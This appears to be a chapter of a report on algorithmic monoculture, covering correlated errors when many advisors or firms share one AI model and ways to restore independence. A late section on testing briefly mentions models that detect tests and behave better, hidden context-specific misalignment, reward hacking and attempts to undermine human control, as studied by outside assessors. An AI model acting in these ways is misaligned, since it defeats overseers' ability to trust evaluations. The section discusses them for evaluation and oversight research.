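These cases fit the argument but don't prove it. Persaud chose them knowing how they had ended, and a real economic shock can also make several currencies fall together. He accepts that investors may have had good reasons both to enter Asia and to leave. VaR limits also stop individual firms from taking ever larger risks in calm years, a benefit his examples leave out.

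Jon Danielsson, an economist at the London School of Economics, distinguishes exogenous risk, which comes from outside the market, from endogenous risk, which traders create by reacting to one another. In a 2022 paper, he and his colleagues argue that AI is well suited to exogenous risk, because it can learn from many past events and has clear objectives. Endogenous risk is harder to learn, because past prices don't show how traders will react next time. *Artificial intelligence and systemic risk* (Cecchetti, Lumsdaine and colleagues, 2025) quotes the paper's argument about exogenous risk. The report comes from an advisory committee of the European Systemic Risk Board (ESRB), which monitors dangers to the European Union's financial system.

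### August 2007

In the second week of August 2007, several of the most successful hedge funds suffered record losses, even though the American stock market rose on two of their worst days. The funds used computer models to choose hundreds of shares to buy and hundreds to sell short (selling borrowed shares, hoping to buy them back for less). A fund with equal amounts on both sides should gain or lose little when the whole market moves.

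Khandani and Lo (2007), in *What Happened To The Quants In August 2007?*, had no access to the funds' records, so they simulated a simple strategy with real share prices. Each day, it bought the previous day's worst performers and sold short the best. The strategy makes money when prices bounce back and loses money when the same shares keep falling, as they may when a large owner is selling all its shares. The table shows its returns with two levels of borrowing.

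| Day in August 2007 | Positions worth twice the fund's capital | Positions worth eight times its capital |
|---|---|---|
| Tuesday 7 | −1.16% | −4.64% |
| Wednesday 8 | −2.83% | −11.33% |
| Thursday 9 | −2.86% | −11.43% |
| Friday 10 | +5.92% | +23.67% |

With the higher level of borrowing, a fund that started Tuesday with $100 million would have had about $75 million by Thursday evening. If it had kept all its positions, it would have recovered to $93 million on Friday. If it had cut them in half before Friday, which would have seemed prudent, it would have ended with $84 million.

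Khandani and Lo infer from the losses and the quick recovery that one or more large funds had to sell quickly, perhaps to raise cash after losing money on mortgage investments. Prices would probably not have recovered so fast if bad news about the companies had caused the losses. The sales hurt other funds with similar positions, which then reduced their risk and pushed prices further in the same direction. Khandani and Lo call their account tentative because it relies on one simple strategy and indirect evidence. But the size of the simulated losses is plausible, since press reports at the time put real funds' losses for the month between 5% and 30%.

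The finance chief of Goldman Sachs said the bank had seen "25-standard deviation moves, several days in a row". If returns followed a bell curve, even one such day would be practically impossible. Khandani and Lo conclude that the risk models were inadequate because they left out the effect of the funds' own selling. A model based only on past prices can't account for a mass sale if none has happened before.

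A follow-up with the same main title, by Khandani and Lo (2008), used records of individual trades. It suggests that the selling began in July, followed by a burst on 1 August between 10:45 and 11:30 and a longer one on the morning of 6 August. Trades were moving prices much more even before the worst days. The paper estimates that a $5,000 trade on 26 July moved prices as much as a $353,000 trade had on 2 July.

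From 8 August, market-makers, the traders who normally buy when others want to sell, seem to have withdrawn some of their money when it was most needed. They had lost money on the two previous days, and the hedge funds among them had no duty to keep trading. Their usual role of trading against the crowd resembled that of an agency that dissents from the other four.

### Models, positions and borrowing

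Funds can lose money together just because they hold the same positions. Khandani and Lo imagine several large funds that buy every share with an odd identification number and sell short every share with an even one. If one fund has to close its positions quickly, it pushes odd-numbered shares down and even-numbered shares up. All the other funds then lose money, even though their rule makes no forecast that could be wrong.

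Sharing a model matters here mainly because it leads funds to take the same positions. Funds that study the same price history tend to find the same patterns, and many funds in 2007 also used risk software from the same few vendors. If one vendor's software understated the risk of both Japanese bonds and American shares, a fund holding the bonds and a fund holding the shares could both lose more than they expected, but neither fund's sales would directly reduce the value of the other's holdings.

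Borrowing makes the losses larger and forces funds to close positions in response. In the simulated strategy, a fund with $100 million of capital and $800 million of positions lost about $25 million in three days. To restore its original ratio of positions to capital, it would have had to close about $200 million of positions. With only $200 million of positions, it would have lost about $7 million and had to close about $13 million.

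In August 1998, Long-Term Capital Management, a hedge fund with very large debts, was close to collapse, and funds that traded bonds were selling in a hurry. Khandani and Lo found that the share-trading strategy they studied was almost unaffected. By 2007, more money was following such strategies, and more firms traded both shares and debt. The strategy's average return had also fallen from 0.57% a day in 1998 to 0.13%, before trading costs. To earn as much as in 1998, a fund would have had to raise its positions from twice its capital to almost nine times. The comparison can't show how much each of these changes contributed to the losses in 2007.

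Each fund also had a reason to keep borrowing. All would have been safer if they had agreed to borrow less, but any fund that broke the agreement would have earned more than those that kept it. The hiring firms in Kleinberg and Raghavan's theorem face a similar conflict, since each does better by using the shared ranking even when the group does worse.

The five port agencies share a model, but they have no positions to sell and no lenders to repay. August 2007 is therefore poor evidence about how often a shared model gives false advice, though it is better evidence that firms can depend on one another without knowing it. In 2007, Khandani and Lo assumed some people in the industry knew exactly what had happened. A year later, they thought even those directly involved might not have understood the wider situation.

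### Insurers and natural disasters

Insurance against natural disasters is closer to the port case, because forecasts do not affect hurricanes. Insurers set their prices and reserves using catastrophe models, which simulate many possible storms or earthquakes and estimate the resulting claims. Many insurers get these models from the same few vendors. If a popular model underestimates the flooding that follows a hurricane, all the insurers that use it may hold too little money for the same storm.

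The Future of Humanity Institute, a former research centre at Oxford University, studied this problem with the insurer Amlin. To see what using a variety of models can and can't achieve, suppose there are ten insurers, and any model has a 10% chance of badly underestimating a given storm. An underestimate bankrupts every insurer that uses that model.

| Models in use | Average number of bankrupt insurers | Chance that at least one goes bankrupt | Chance that all ten do |
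|---|---|---|---|
| One, shared by all ten | 1 | 10% | 10% |
| Five, each used by two | 1 | 41% | 1 in 100,000 |

The extra models don't reduce the average number of bankruptcies, and they make it more likely that some insurer will fail. But at least a few insurers almost always survive to pay claims and sell new policies. This result assumes that the five models' errors are independent, which is unlikely if their makers all learned from the same storm records.

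Heinrich, Sabuco and Farmer built a much more detailed simulation of the insurance industry to compare industries that use few risk models with industries that use many. With too few models, more insurers defaulted, more claims went unpaid and the industry made less profit. Reinsurance, which insurers buy to cover their own largest losses, reduced the problem but did not remove it. These results come from simulated firms. Real insurers have usually coped well with disasters, and Khandani and Lo note that most hold enough capital to do so. The exception is when too much money enters the business and competition pushes premiums so low that some firms can't cover their costs.

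### AI investors in a simulated run

Anand, Kazinnik and colleagues (2026), in *Financial stability in the age of artificial intelligence*, tested whether AI systems could cause a run like those that bring down banks. The European Central Bank published their simulation in its research bulletin in May. In the simulation, several AI investors own shares in a fund, and each decides whether to withdraw its money. If the economy is weak enough, the fund fails whatever they do. If it is strong enough, the fund survives even if they all withdraw. Between these extremes, each investor's best choice depends on what the others do.

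Some of the investors used Q-learning, a simple kind of reinforcement learning that scores each action and updates the scores by trial and error. These investors all withdrew, even when the economy was strong and they had no good reason to. Anand and colleagues attribute this to the hot stove effect, named after Mark Twain's remark that a cat that has sat on a hot stove will never sit on a cold one either.

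Suppose that staying in the fund pays $2 nine times out of ten and nothing otherwise, while withdrawing always pays $1. Staying is better, since it pays $1.80 on average. But if an algorithm moves its estimate halfway towards each new result, one failure lowers its estimate for staying from $1.80 to $0.90, and it starts to withdraw. It then gets few of the good results that would correct the estimate. If every investor learns this way, they can all make the same mistake without copying one another.

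Other investors were large language models (LLMs), the kind of AI that the port agencies use. They never withdrew when the economy was strong. When its strength was intermediate, they disagreed, even though they were copies of one model with the same instructions. Economic theory allows two outcomes in that range, everyone staying or everyone withdrawing, because it makes sense for each investor to do what the others do. The copies had no basis for expecting one outcome over the other, and their expectations differed. Kazinnik calls this dependence on the AI's design "a new form of model risk" in an interview with Stanford Digital Economy Lab (2025).

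This disagreement should do little to reassure the minister, because what the buyer's statutes say does not depend on what the agencies expect one another to write. Fortuna and Bertalanič found that, on numerical questions with one right answer, most of a typical model's error was the same every time it answered. In the simulation, when each LLM privately received its own slightly inaccurate information about the economy, the LLMs' expectations became more alike and they took the same action. In the port case, a private document could instead make the agencies' advice differ, because one of them might find the missing clause in it.

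### Whether language models follow the crowd

Federal Reserve economists Hansen and Lee (2025) found in *Financial Stability Implications of Generative AI* that language models copied others less often than people did. They used language models to repeat a laboratory experiment earlier run with 32 finance professionals. Participants traded an asset of unknown value. Each received a private clue about the value and could see what had happened in the market so far.

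People's decisions matched their private clues 46% to 51% of the time, depending on the version of the experiment, while the models' decisions did so 61% to 97% of the time. Around 20% of people's decisions were part of information cascades, in which traders disregard their own clues because of what others have done. At most 9% of the models' decisions were, and in those cases the models traded against the market trend. The models sometimes relied too much on their own clues and gave too little weight to other people's trades, which can contain useful information. When Hansen and Lee told the models how to maximise profits, the models took more account of earlier trades but still tended not to follow the crowd.

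But the models made very few rational decisions when Hansen and Lee changed the colours of the clues. The original experiment used neutral colours, whereas they used red for a clue that the asset was probably valuable and green for a clue that it was probably not. The results are averages over four models from three developers, all from 2024 or early 2025. The colours acted as a trigger, and a similar trigger could affect many traders at once.

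Hansen and Lee also say that their study does not cover many investors using one model. A trader who relies on private information protects the market only if that information differs from what others have. If ten traders rely on the same AI model's reading of a company's accounts, one misreading can mislead all ten. The experiment's measure of herding would still be zero, because no trader copied another.

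### How a simulated market broke up a consensus

The models in *When Shippers Become Algorithms* (Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari, 2026) agreed at first. Fifty AI agents, built on models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, chose among 20 trucking companies on each of 30 simulated days. On the first day, OpenAI's models sent 34 to 38 of the 50 requests to the same company, which was also the most common first choice of the other two developers' models. This agreement was not necessarily a mistake, because the companies differed in price and reliability, and a simple scoring formula also concentrated demand strongly.

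The rules of the market determined how much of the agreement lasted. Each company had a limited daily capacity, which forced many shippers to use their second or third choice. Popular companies also became more expensive. A company asked to carry twice its capacity raised its price by 10% for the next day. After five such days its price would be about 60% higher, unless it had reached the market's upper limit. Some shippers then tried cheap, unrated newcomers, which gave those companies a chance to earn ratings.

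Showing the agents how much capacity each company had left reduced concentration by a third and doubled the shippers' gains. Dividing the shippers among three developers' models had no clearly detectable effect. A platform could also affect concentration by changing how many companies it showed each agent. Concentration rose sharply with OpenAI's and Google's models when the list grew from 10 companies to 15, but not with Anthropic's.

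Freight prices led the agents to choose differently because a crowded option became less attractive. In August 2007, price changes pushed the funds in the same direction because losses forced them to reduce their positions. The same degree of agreement among AI models could therefore fade in one market and cause a crisis in another. Prices don't reduce agreement on the minister's question, because answering "no" doesn't become less attractive when four other agencies have already done so.

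### What real portfolios show

The evidence about AI so far comes from simulations and laboratory experiments, but *Artificial Intelligence and Systemic Risk* (Meng and Chen, 2026) looks for similar effects in the portfolios of 10,957 American investment institutions from 2013 to 2024. The study covers 99.5 million holdings of US shares, which large institutions must report every quarter on Form 13F.

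Meng and Chen start from a mathematical model in which AI users receive similar signals and their trades affect the values that the AI is trying to predict. They calculate

r = φρβ/λ′,

where φ is the share of institutions that use AI, ρ is how similar their signals are, β is how strongly prices feed back into those values, and λ′ is how much trading moves prices. As in the example of forced sales, the total effect is 1/(1 − r) times the original shock. Meng and Chen estimate φ at about 0.70, ρ at 0.60 and β at 0.28, and put r between 0.15 and 0.35. Losses in extreme events would then be 18% to 54% larger than without the feedback.

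Meng and Chen calculated that range from their model and did not observe it in a crash. The estimate of φ also comes from how similar portfolios have become, not from a separate count of AI users. Oddly, the danger in their formula grows as λ′ falls, which they describe as a loss of market depth. But by their own definition, a lower price impact means a deeper market, where a large sale should do less damage.

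Similar portfolios don't show that AI made them similar, because managers who adopt AI may have been alike already. Meng and Chen try to solve this with a shift-share instrument, which predicts a manager's use of AI from the manager's openness to technology before the period began, combined with how much all the other institutions were converging. The prediction is reasonably strong, with an F statistic of 22.7 against a usual minimum of about 10. As an alternative, they use growth in the supply of AI computing power.

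Even with a strong prediction, the method works only if these two ingredients affect portfolios solely through AI. If managers who like technology bought more shares in large technology companies as those companies grew, their portfolios would have converged even without AI. Researchers using the instrument could then wrongly attribute the convergence to AI.

Meng and Chen also try to distinguish the effects of shared signals from those of borrowing. If AI users receive the same signals, they argue, the spread of their returns should be about the same in a crisis as in calm periods. If borrowing is the cause, the spread should widen, because firms cut their debts at different speeds. In periods of stress, the spread among AI users was 1.08 times its calm-period size, which is not clearly different from no change, while the spread among other institutions was 1.41 times its calm-period size.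 These results are consistent with shared signals, but Meng and Chen acknowledge that quarterly data and few crises make the test weak.

Quarterly filings would have missed almost all of the funds' crash and recovery in August 2007, because they list only what an institution held on the last day of each quarter. Form 13F also leaves out short positions, which made up half of the strategy Khandani and Lo simulated. To find a similar event caused by AI, researchers would probably need daily records of positions and borrowing, and evidence of which models the firms used.

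### How the official warning compares

Cecchetti and colleagues list 11 existing features of AI that could make the financial system more fragile. One is model uniformity, another name for algorithmic monoculture. They expect it to lead firms to hold similar investments and react to news in similar ways, and they link it to four of their five sources of systemic risk. But they don't estimate how large these effects would be. They also point out that finance had this problem before AI, because risk managers learn from the same textbooks and follow the same best practices.

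The table separates what the recent studies took from real markets from what they simulated or calculated.

| Study | From real markets | Simulated or calculated |
|---|---|---|
| Khandani and Lo | Share prices and trades | The funds' strategies |
| Meng and Chen | Quarterly holdings | The increase in extreme losses |
| Anand and colleagues | None | AI investors and a fund |
| Hansen and Lee | None, though people took part in the original experiment | AI traders |
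| Ezaki and colleagues | Some rules of freight trading | AI shippers and trucking companies |

The simulations suggest that Cecchetti and colleagues' warning about uniform reactions fits some kinds of AI, such as the Q-learning investors, but not others, such as the language models that disagreed about whether to withdraw. Anand and colleagues cite research that attributes 60% to 70% of share trading in the United States and other major markets to algorithms that use machine learning. That figure doesn't show how many of these algorithms learn as the Q-learning investors did, or how many have similar positions.

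The warning about speed has more support from past events. Fast trading programs have already caused flash crashes, in which prices collapse and recover within minutes, though Cecchetti and colleagues say the damage has been limited so far. A column in Naked Capitalism's *Artificial Intelligence and Financial Stability* (2025) predicts that AI will bring "faster, more vicious financial crises". Danielsson and Uthemann, whom Hansen and Lee cite, make a similar argument. None of these studies identifies a crisis that AI has already made worse. Cecchetti and colleagues think existing regulatory tools are broadly adequate, with some adjustments.

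They also describe a danger in discovering an error, because users tend to lose trust in an algorithm quickly once they see it fail. If many banks learned at the same time that their shared model had underestimated a risk, they might all sell the affected investments at once, and this correction could start a crisis. The port agencies could all correct their papers at once without causing such harm, as long as somebody told them about the missing clause before the minister signed.

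## Ways to restore independence, and what they cost

Giving the five agencies different AI models could make their mistakes less alike. Someone has to coordinate this, because agencies that each choose the most accurate model will tend to choose the same one. Rival developers' models often make the same mistakes, so the minister's office would also have to check which questions each model gets wrong, as well as how many.

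### Models that fail on different questions

*Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model* (Turkmen, Buyukates and Bastopcu, 2026) proves that if models' errors are independent, a buyer who can afford only a few does best to combine the most accurate ones. If the models share errors, a weaker model that fails on different questions can add more than a stronger one. In one of the paper's examples, a group of strong models with an average accuracy of 81% got a medical question wrong because most of them made the same mistake, while a mixed group that averaged 72% got it right.

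One method builds the group one model at a time, adding whichever model contributes the most information beyond what those already chosen provide. On medical questions, general knowledge questions and film reviews, the groups it built did better than groups of the same size chosen by accuracy. The buyer needs a set of questions with known answers to use this method.

But a less accurate group has to be much more varied to compensate. Suppose the minister can follow the majority of either three leading models, each wrong 10% of the time, or three weaker ones, each wrong 15% of the time. The models in each group copy one source on some questions and answer the rest independently, so the share of copied questions equals the correlation between their errors. The first two rows use the correlations that Hossain and colleagues measured for leading and smaller models.

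| Group | Each model wrong | Error correlation | Majority wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leading models | 10% | 0.56 | 6.8% |
| Weaker models | 15% | 0.20 | 7.9% |
| Weaker models, fully independent | 15% | 0 | 6.1% |

The weaker group does better only if its correlation is below about 0.08, which is lower than any reported for language models in the studies above.

Adding more models has a limit too. Turkmen and colleagues assume that every model has a hidden score on each question, that part of the score is common to all the models, and that a model errs when its score is too low. If each model's error rate is e and the correlation between scores is ρ, the group's error rate can't fall below

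Φ(Φ⁻¹(e)/√ρ),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. For models that are each wrong 10% of the time, this floor is 2.1% when ρ is 0.4 and 4.9% when ρ is 0.6.

A buyer would often do better with one good model than with a vote among several. Donghwan Kim (2026), in *Are Diversity Metrics Measuring Diversity?*, formed all 4,060 possible groups of three from 30 models and had each group vote on difficult exam questions. The vote beat the group's best member in only 10% of groups. A buyer may not know which model is best, so Kim also picked each group's best model using half of the questions and tested it on the other half. The vote beat that model in 19% of groups.

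In every group, another member correctly answered some questions that the best member got wrong. Voting usually didn't select these correct answers, but a minister who investigated each disagreement could find them. Manrique and colleagues found that 15 models combined did worse on Colombian law than the best one alone. They conclude that reliability has to come from better models or from grounding, which means giving the model the relevant text. In the port case, attaching the full statutes might help more than buying a second model.

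Variety among models is also hard to measure. One measure that Kim tested counts how often at least one of two models is wrong. It ranked groups of models almost exactly as their average error rate did, so a buyer who used it to choose the most "diverse" group would mostly get bad models. After Kim controlled for accuracy, the most dependable predictor of the benefit of voting was how often two models failed together, but the link was modest.

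### What mixed models achieved in software

Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, repeated Knight and Leveson's missile interceptor experiment with AI instead of students writing the programs. They combined 23 models with five coding tools and three programming languages, which gave 69 attempts. Forty-eight programs passed the 200 entry tests and were then tested on a million random inputs.

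Two or more programs failed together on 429 inputs, compared with 115 expected if they had failed independently. A single program failed on 387 inputs on average, while a majority vote of three failed on 131, about two thirds fewer. If the programs had failed independently at the same rates, a vote of three would have failed on fewer than one input in a million.

The average combines two extremes. About 68% of the groups of three never failed, while the rest failed on about 416 inputs each, close to the maximum of 419, because at least two of their three programs usually had the same fault. The programs had to decide whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size. Many calculated the circle that passes through all three points, which can be much larger than the smallest circle that contains them.

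Using different coding tools did little to prevent this. Among pairs of programs that had each failed at least once, 65% of those built with the same tool failed on exactly the same inputs, compared with 55% of those built with different tools. No program built with OpenAI's Codex failed, so a buyer who had known this could have used one of them and skipped the vote. The experiment covers one task with one program per combination, so Codex might not do as well elsewhere.

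Taking a vote among three versions costs roughly three times as much to write and run as using one. The five agencies already pay for five subscriptions, so switching to different models would mostly mean losing a joint discount, doing more security reviews, and accepting more mistakes at the agencies that get less accurate models.

### Training several models on the same data

A developer could also try to add variety by training several versions of its product and giving each agency a different one. In *Monoculture Robust Learning* (November 2026), Cohen, Kleinberg and Reingold worked out when this helps. Their theory covers the probability that several models all fail on the same case when only one set of training data is available.

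Whether training several models separately restores independence depends on why a model fails. Suppose each trained model has a 50% chance of overlooking veto clauses. If that depends on random choices in training, the chance that five models trained separately on the same data all overlook them is about 3%. If it depends on what is in the data, the chance is still 50%, and training more models on that data doesn't help.

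Cohen and colleagues proved that retraining reduces joint failure quickly for replicable methods. A method is replicable if it usually produces the same model from different samples of data when its random choices stay the same. Its result depends little on which sample it receives, so new random choices can produce a different model.

Retraining can't supply examples that the data lack. If one statute in 1,000 contains a foreign veto and a developer trains on 1,000 statutes picked at random, there is a 37% chance that none of them contains a veto, and every version trained on them may then miss such clauses. With 5,000 statutes, the chance falls to 0.7%. Each further tenfold reduction takes about 2,300 more statutes, and Cohen and colleagues proved that, in the worst case, no training method can avoid a data requirement that grows in this way.

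The theory covers programs that sort cases into two classes, and it may not apply to models that draft policy papers. Training a leading model is also so expensive that a developer is unlikely to do it five times for variety. Fine-tuning five copies of one model would be cheaper, but all five would share any gap in the base model that fine-tuning didn't fill.

### Asking people before they see the AI's answer

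Agencies can instead protect the independence of their staff. In the hybrid confirmation tree, one person decides a case without seeing the AI's answer, and the AI decides it separately. If they agree, the agency accepts their answer. If they disagree, a second person who also hasn't seen the AI's answer decides.

*Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) compared this with the usual arrangement, in which a person sees the AI's advice and then decides. It used ten existing datasets with more than 41,000 judgements on subjects such as skin cancer, faked videos and criminal rearrest. It simulated the tree by pairing people who had judged the same case without AI help.

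The tree was more accurate on all ten datasets, by 0.2 to 6.6 percentage points and by 4.45 points overall. It did better because people often ignore good advice. When the AI was right and a person had initially disagreed, the person switched to the AI's answer after seeing it only 34% of the time. In the tree, the second person sided with the AI in 71% of such cases.

But the tree did not catch more of the AI's mistakes. When the AI was wrong and the first person was right, the second person rejected the AI's answer only 47% of the time, whereas advised people kept their own correct answer 80% of the time. In the cases the AI got wrong, the tree was about 12 points less accurate than advised people and 17 points less accurate than people with no AI. It was still more accurate overall because the AI was right in 77% of cases.

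The design of the tree explains much of this. Suppose each person is right with probability h and the AI with probability a, and that their errors are independent. The tree is then right with probability

ha + h²(1 − a) + ha(1 − h).

The first term covers cases where the first person and the AI are both right. The second covers cases where the AI is wrong but both people are right. The third covers cases where the first person is wrong but the AI and the second person are right. If people are right 80% of the time and the AI 90%, the tree is right 92.8% of the time, better than either. When the AI is wrong, though, the tree is right only 64% of the time, because both people have to be right, while one person working alone would be right 80% of the time.

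The port agencies could each use the tree with the model they share. If the model gives the wrong answer, that there is no veto, and people independently get the question right 80% of the time, each agency accepts the mistake 36% of the time and a majority of the five is wrong 25% of the time. If the question is hard enough that people are right only half the time, those figures rise to 75% and 90%. People in the ten datasets tended to struggle with the cases that the AI got wrong, so the higher figures may be nearer the truth.

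The tree usually remained more accurate than advised people even when they also saw an explanation of the AI's reasoning. In 16 such comparisons, it was more accurate in 11, about equal in two and less accurate in three. The three in which it was less accurate all came from a test of spotting fake hotel reviews, where people without help were right only 51% of the time. A second opinion adds little when its accuracy is close to chance, so agencies should give the deciding role to their most experienced staff.

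The main cost is the second person, who was needed in 22% to 49% of cases. An earlier paper, *The hybrid confirmation tree* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026), compared the tree with a vote of three people. On six datasets, the tree was up to 10 points more accurate and used 28% to 44% fewer human judgements. It therefore saves money when it replaces a vote of three people, but costs more when it replaces a single person with an AI assistant. The paper also shows that the benefit shrinks as people's errors become more like the AI's, which could happen if staff learned their work from the same AI.

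All these tests involved a choice between two answers. A policy paper contains dozens of claims, and an analyst who writes the paper unaided loses much of the time the model was supposed to save. Managers would also find it hard to make sure nobody had consulted the model first.

A less demanding option is to keep only some agencies away from the model. Suppose three of the five agencies repeat a model that is wrong on 2% of questions, while the other two work without it and are independently wrong 20% of the time. The majority is still wrong on 2% of questions, but all five are wrong on only 0.08%. The drawback is more false alarms, which may be acceptable for a port sale. The papers conflict on about 37% of questions, nearly always because an unaided agency has made a mistake.

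### Recording where the advice came from

A minister who can't make the advisors independent can at least ask how independent they were. Each of the five agencies could attach a short record to its paper, listing which model and version its analysts used, which sources they gave it, and which of those sources a person had read.

| Agency | Model | Source for the buyer's statutes | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
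| Finance ministry | Model A | Model's own summary | Safe |
| Transport ministry | Contractor's version of model A | Model's own summary | Safe |
| Competition authority | Model A | Model's own summary | Safe |
| Customs service | Model B | English summary found online | Safe |
| Intelligence agency | None | Original text, read by a lawyer | Dangerous |

These estimates assume that both answers were equally likely beforehand and that each independent source is right 80% of the time. If the minister treats the papers as five independent sources, the four-to-one majority implies a 98% chance that the sale is safe. If the three papers based on model A count as one source, the chance falls to 80%. If model A learned its summary from the same web page that the customs service found, all four papers count as one source and the chance is 50%. It falls below 50% if the minister gives more weight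 to a lawyer who has read the original than to a summary.

Deciding what to record is harder than it may seem. Ghanem (2026), in *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, discusses software that AI writes, protects and tests, and lists six things that two AI systems can share:

- training data
- a common ancestor model
- a developer and its training methods
- tools, instructions and search sources
- the method of checking, such as another AI model or a fixed program
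- the standard that the check uses, such as a written requirement or the model's own expectation

Buying from different developers mainly changes the third. Ghanem notes that a leading engineering standard treats a checker as independent if it is technically, managerially and financially separate from the developer. Two organisations can meet all three conditions and still license the same model.

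Ghanem therefore proposes measuring independence. An organisation plants errors unrelated to the author's model, then compares how often a checker misses those with how often it misses the author's own errors. If the customs service's model misses 10% of the planted errors but 40% of the errors in the finance ministry's papers, the ratio is 4. A ratio of 1 would mean the author and checker fail independently. Ghanem says nobody has yet measured this directly across all three software roles.

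Without measurements of how often models make the same mistakes, a record of which model each advisor used can also mislead, because a shared developer doesn't reliably predict shared mistakes. A minister could also give too little weight to agreement between advisors who used the same model. If three agencies used model A but each had a lawyer read the statutes, their agreement is nearly as strong as that of three independent opinions. The most useful entry in the record is therefore probably the one that shows who read the original text.

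Filling in the record might take an analyst a few minutes per paper, but some analysts won't know the answers because a specialist product may not reveal which model it uses. An intelligence agency may refuse to name its sources, and any agency that expects the minister to discount AI-assisted work has a reason to understate how much it used AI. Enke and Zimmermann's participants also failed to account for overlaps they could see, so somebody should tell the minister plainly that three of the papers count as one.

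The record is also useful without any calculation. If someone later discovers that model A leaves out veto clauses, officials can use the record to find and correct every paper that relied on that model.

### Testing the shared model once for everyone

The strongest argument for sharing a model is that a team can examine it once, and a single repair then helps everyone who uses it. Suppose each of five agencies can test 200 questions, and a model has a blind spot that affects one question in 500. An agency that tests its own model will miss the blind spot 67% of the time. If all five share a model and pool their tests, they will miss it only 14% of the time, but when they do, it will affect all five.

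Central testing works well for faults that ordinary questions reveal, but less well for faults with a rare trigger. A model may also behave better when it detects a test. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) assesses misalignment that appears only in certain contexts separately from misalignment that appears across a model's behaviour, and argues that the expected harm from unknown context-specific problems is low. It acknowledges, as limits of its assessment, that these problems may be harder to find and more harmful than Anthropic expects, and that models may detect tests more often than Anthropic believes.

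METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reviewed this part of the report in October 2026. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) thought Anthropic was probably right that the risk of catastrophe was low, mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to cause one. They gave less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and training, and called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment".

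That verdict weakens the case for relying on a central test, but not the case for running one. The review describes itself as "relatively lightweight" and used only Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review but made no redactions. The review was also about catastrophic harm, and a model could pass every test of that kind and still overlook foreign veto clauses, because a genuine gap in its legal knowledge is not misalignment.

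Outside assessors have since gained better access. 春夏冬's *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず* (2026), a Japanese news report, says that Anthropic gave six METR staff company computers, office space and nearly the same access to internal tools and systems as its own risk assessors. Anthropic can't veto what they publish about risk, but it can remove confidential details. METR could publish its main conclusions about risk in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative.

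OpenAI named METR, Apollo Research, Goodfire and Transluce as outside assessors in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* on 16 November. Six Apollo Research staff will spend four months looking for signs that models try to undermine human control, according to its *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of how well OpenAI's own tests detect deception, manipulation and reward hacking, in which a model games its grading. Transluce's work is the most relevant to misleading advice, but it is reviewing the tests and may not discover which subjects a model gets wrong.

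Critics quoted in NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) say this is much less than the "employee-like access" OpenAI's chief executive had promised. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, said that the assessors had narrow assignments, that only two of the four seemed able to talk to employees, and that none could read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that no standards for such assessments exist yet, that it expects to deepen the arrangement, and that assessors can ask to speak to more employees.

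Access matters because a test of the finished product can miss problems in how a company builds and uses it. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that some of the worst risks arise inside the company before release, and that others depend on its monitoring and procedures. A ministry needs such access less if it only wants to know whether a model reads port statutes correctly. The five agencies could collect several hundred past questions with known answers and test every new version on them.

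The agencies would have to pay experts to write and check the test answers, and replace the questions before developers could train on them. If testing takes three weeks, the agencies must either use the new version of the model untested or keep the old one for three more weeks, with any faults that the new one fixes. The testers should not use the same model to grade the results, since it may miss its own mistakes.

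### Rules for critical suppliers

No single bank can see how many others depend on its supplier, so financial supervisors have begun to oversee the suppliers directly. The European Union's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which has applied since January 2025, requires financial firms to keep a register of their technology contracts. Before they buy a service for an important function, they must also consider whether they would depend too heavily on one supplier.

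European supervisors can also designate a supplier as critical, then demand information and carry out inspections. They can fine a supplier that refuses to cooperate up to 1% of its average daily worldwide turnover for each day of delay, for up to six months. They can only recommend changes to a critical supplier's services, but national authorities can, as a last resort, order financial firms to stop using that supplier. The first list of critical suppliers, from November 2025, had 19 companies, including Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud and Microsoft, but not OpenAI or Anthropic.

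In Britain, the Treasury can designate a supplier if a failure or disruption of its services could threaten the stability of the financial system or confidence in it. Under rules in force since January 2025, a designated supplier must test how it would cope with severe disruption and report serious incidents to regulators.

Both systems mainly address outages and cyberattacks. Under DORA, an incident is an unplanned event that compromises the security of a firm's networks or information systems. If a model was working normally but left a clause out of 50 banks' legal summaries, the omission would not clearly count as an incident. The supplier could provide uninterrupted service and meet the resilience requirements while misleading all 50 banks.

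Rules about the accuracy of models come closer to addressing the problem. In guidance issued in 2011, the US Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency told each bank to have independent staff challenge its models and to consider whether common assumptions, data or methods could make several of its own models wrong at once. But that guidance, like DORA and the British regime, does not require anyone to check whether different banks' systems give the same wrong answers.

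A supervisor could put the same few hundred questions to every large bank's AI systems and count the wrong answers they share. This would resemble a stress test, in which supervisors ask banks how they would cope with the same imaginary recession. Supervisors would have to write new questions each year, and banks would have to run them on the systems their staff actually use. The results would be most useful on subjects where a shared mistake could make many banks buy or sell the same thing.

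Limiting how many firms may use one model would directly reduce similarity, but it would also reduce accuracy. Suppose 100 banks each make 1,000 routine decisions a year with a model that is wrong 2% of the time, for a total of 2,000 mistakes. A rule that moved half of the banks to a model that is wrong 3% of the time would add 500 mistakes a year. In return, a flaw found in only one of the models would reach at most half of the banks. Heavy rules for suppliers could also backfire by making the market more concentrated, because large companies can afford to comply more easily than small ones.

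Most of this would not help with the port sale, since DORA and the British regime protect the financial system and don't cover advice from ministries. The minister can still set conditions when asking for the papers, for example that two agencies read the statutes before anyone there consults a model, and that all five name the models and sources they used.
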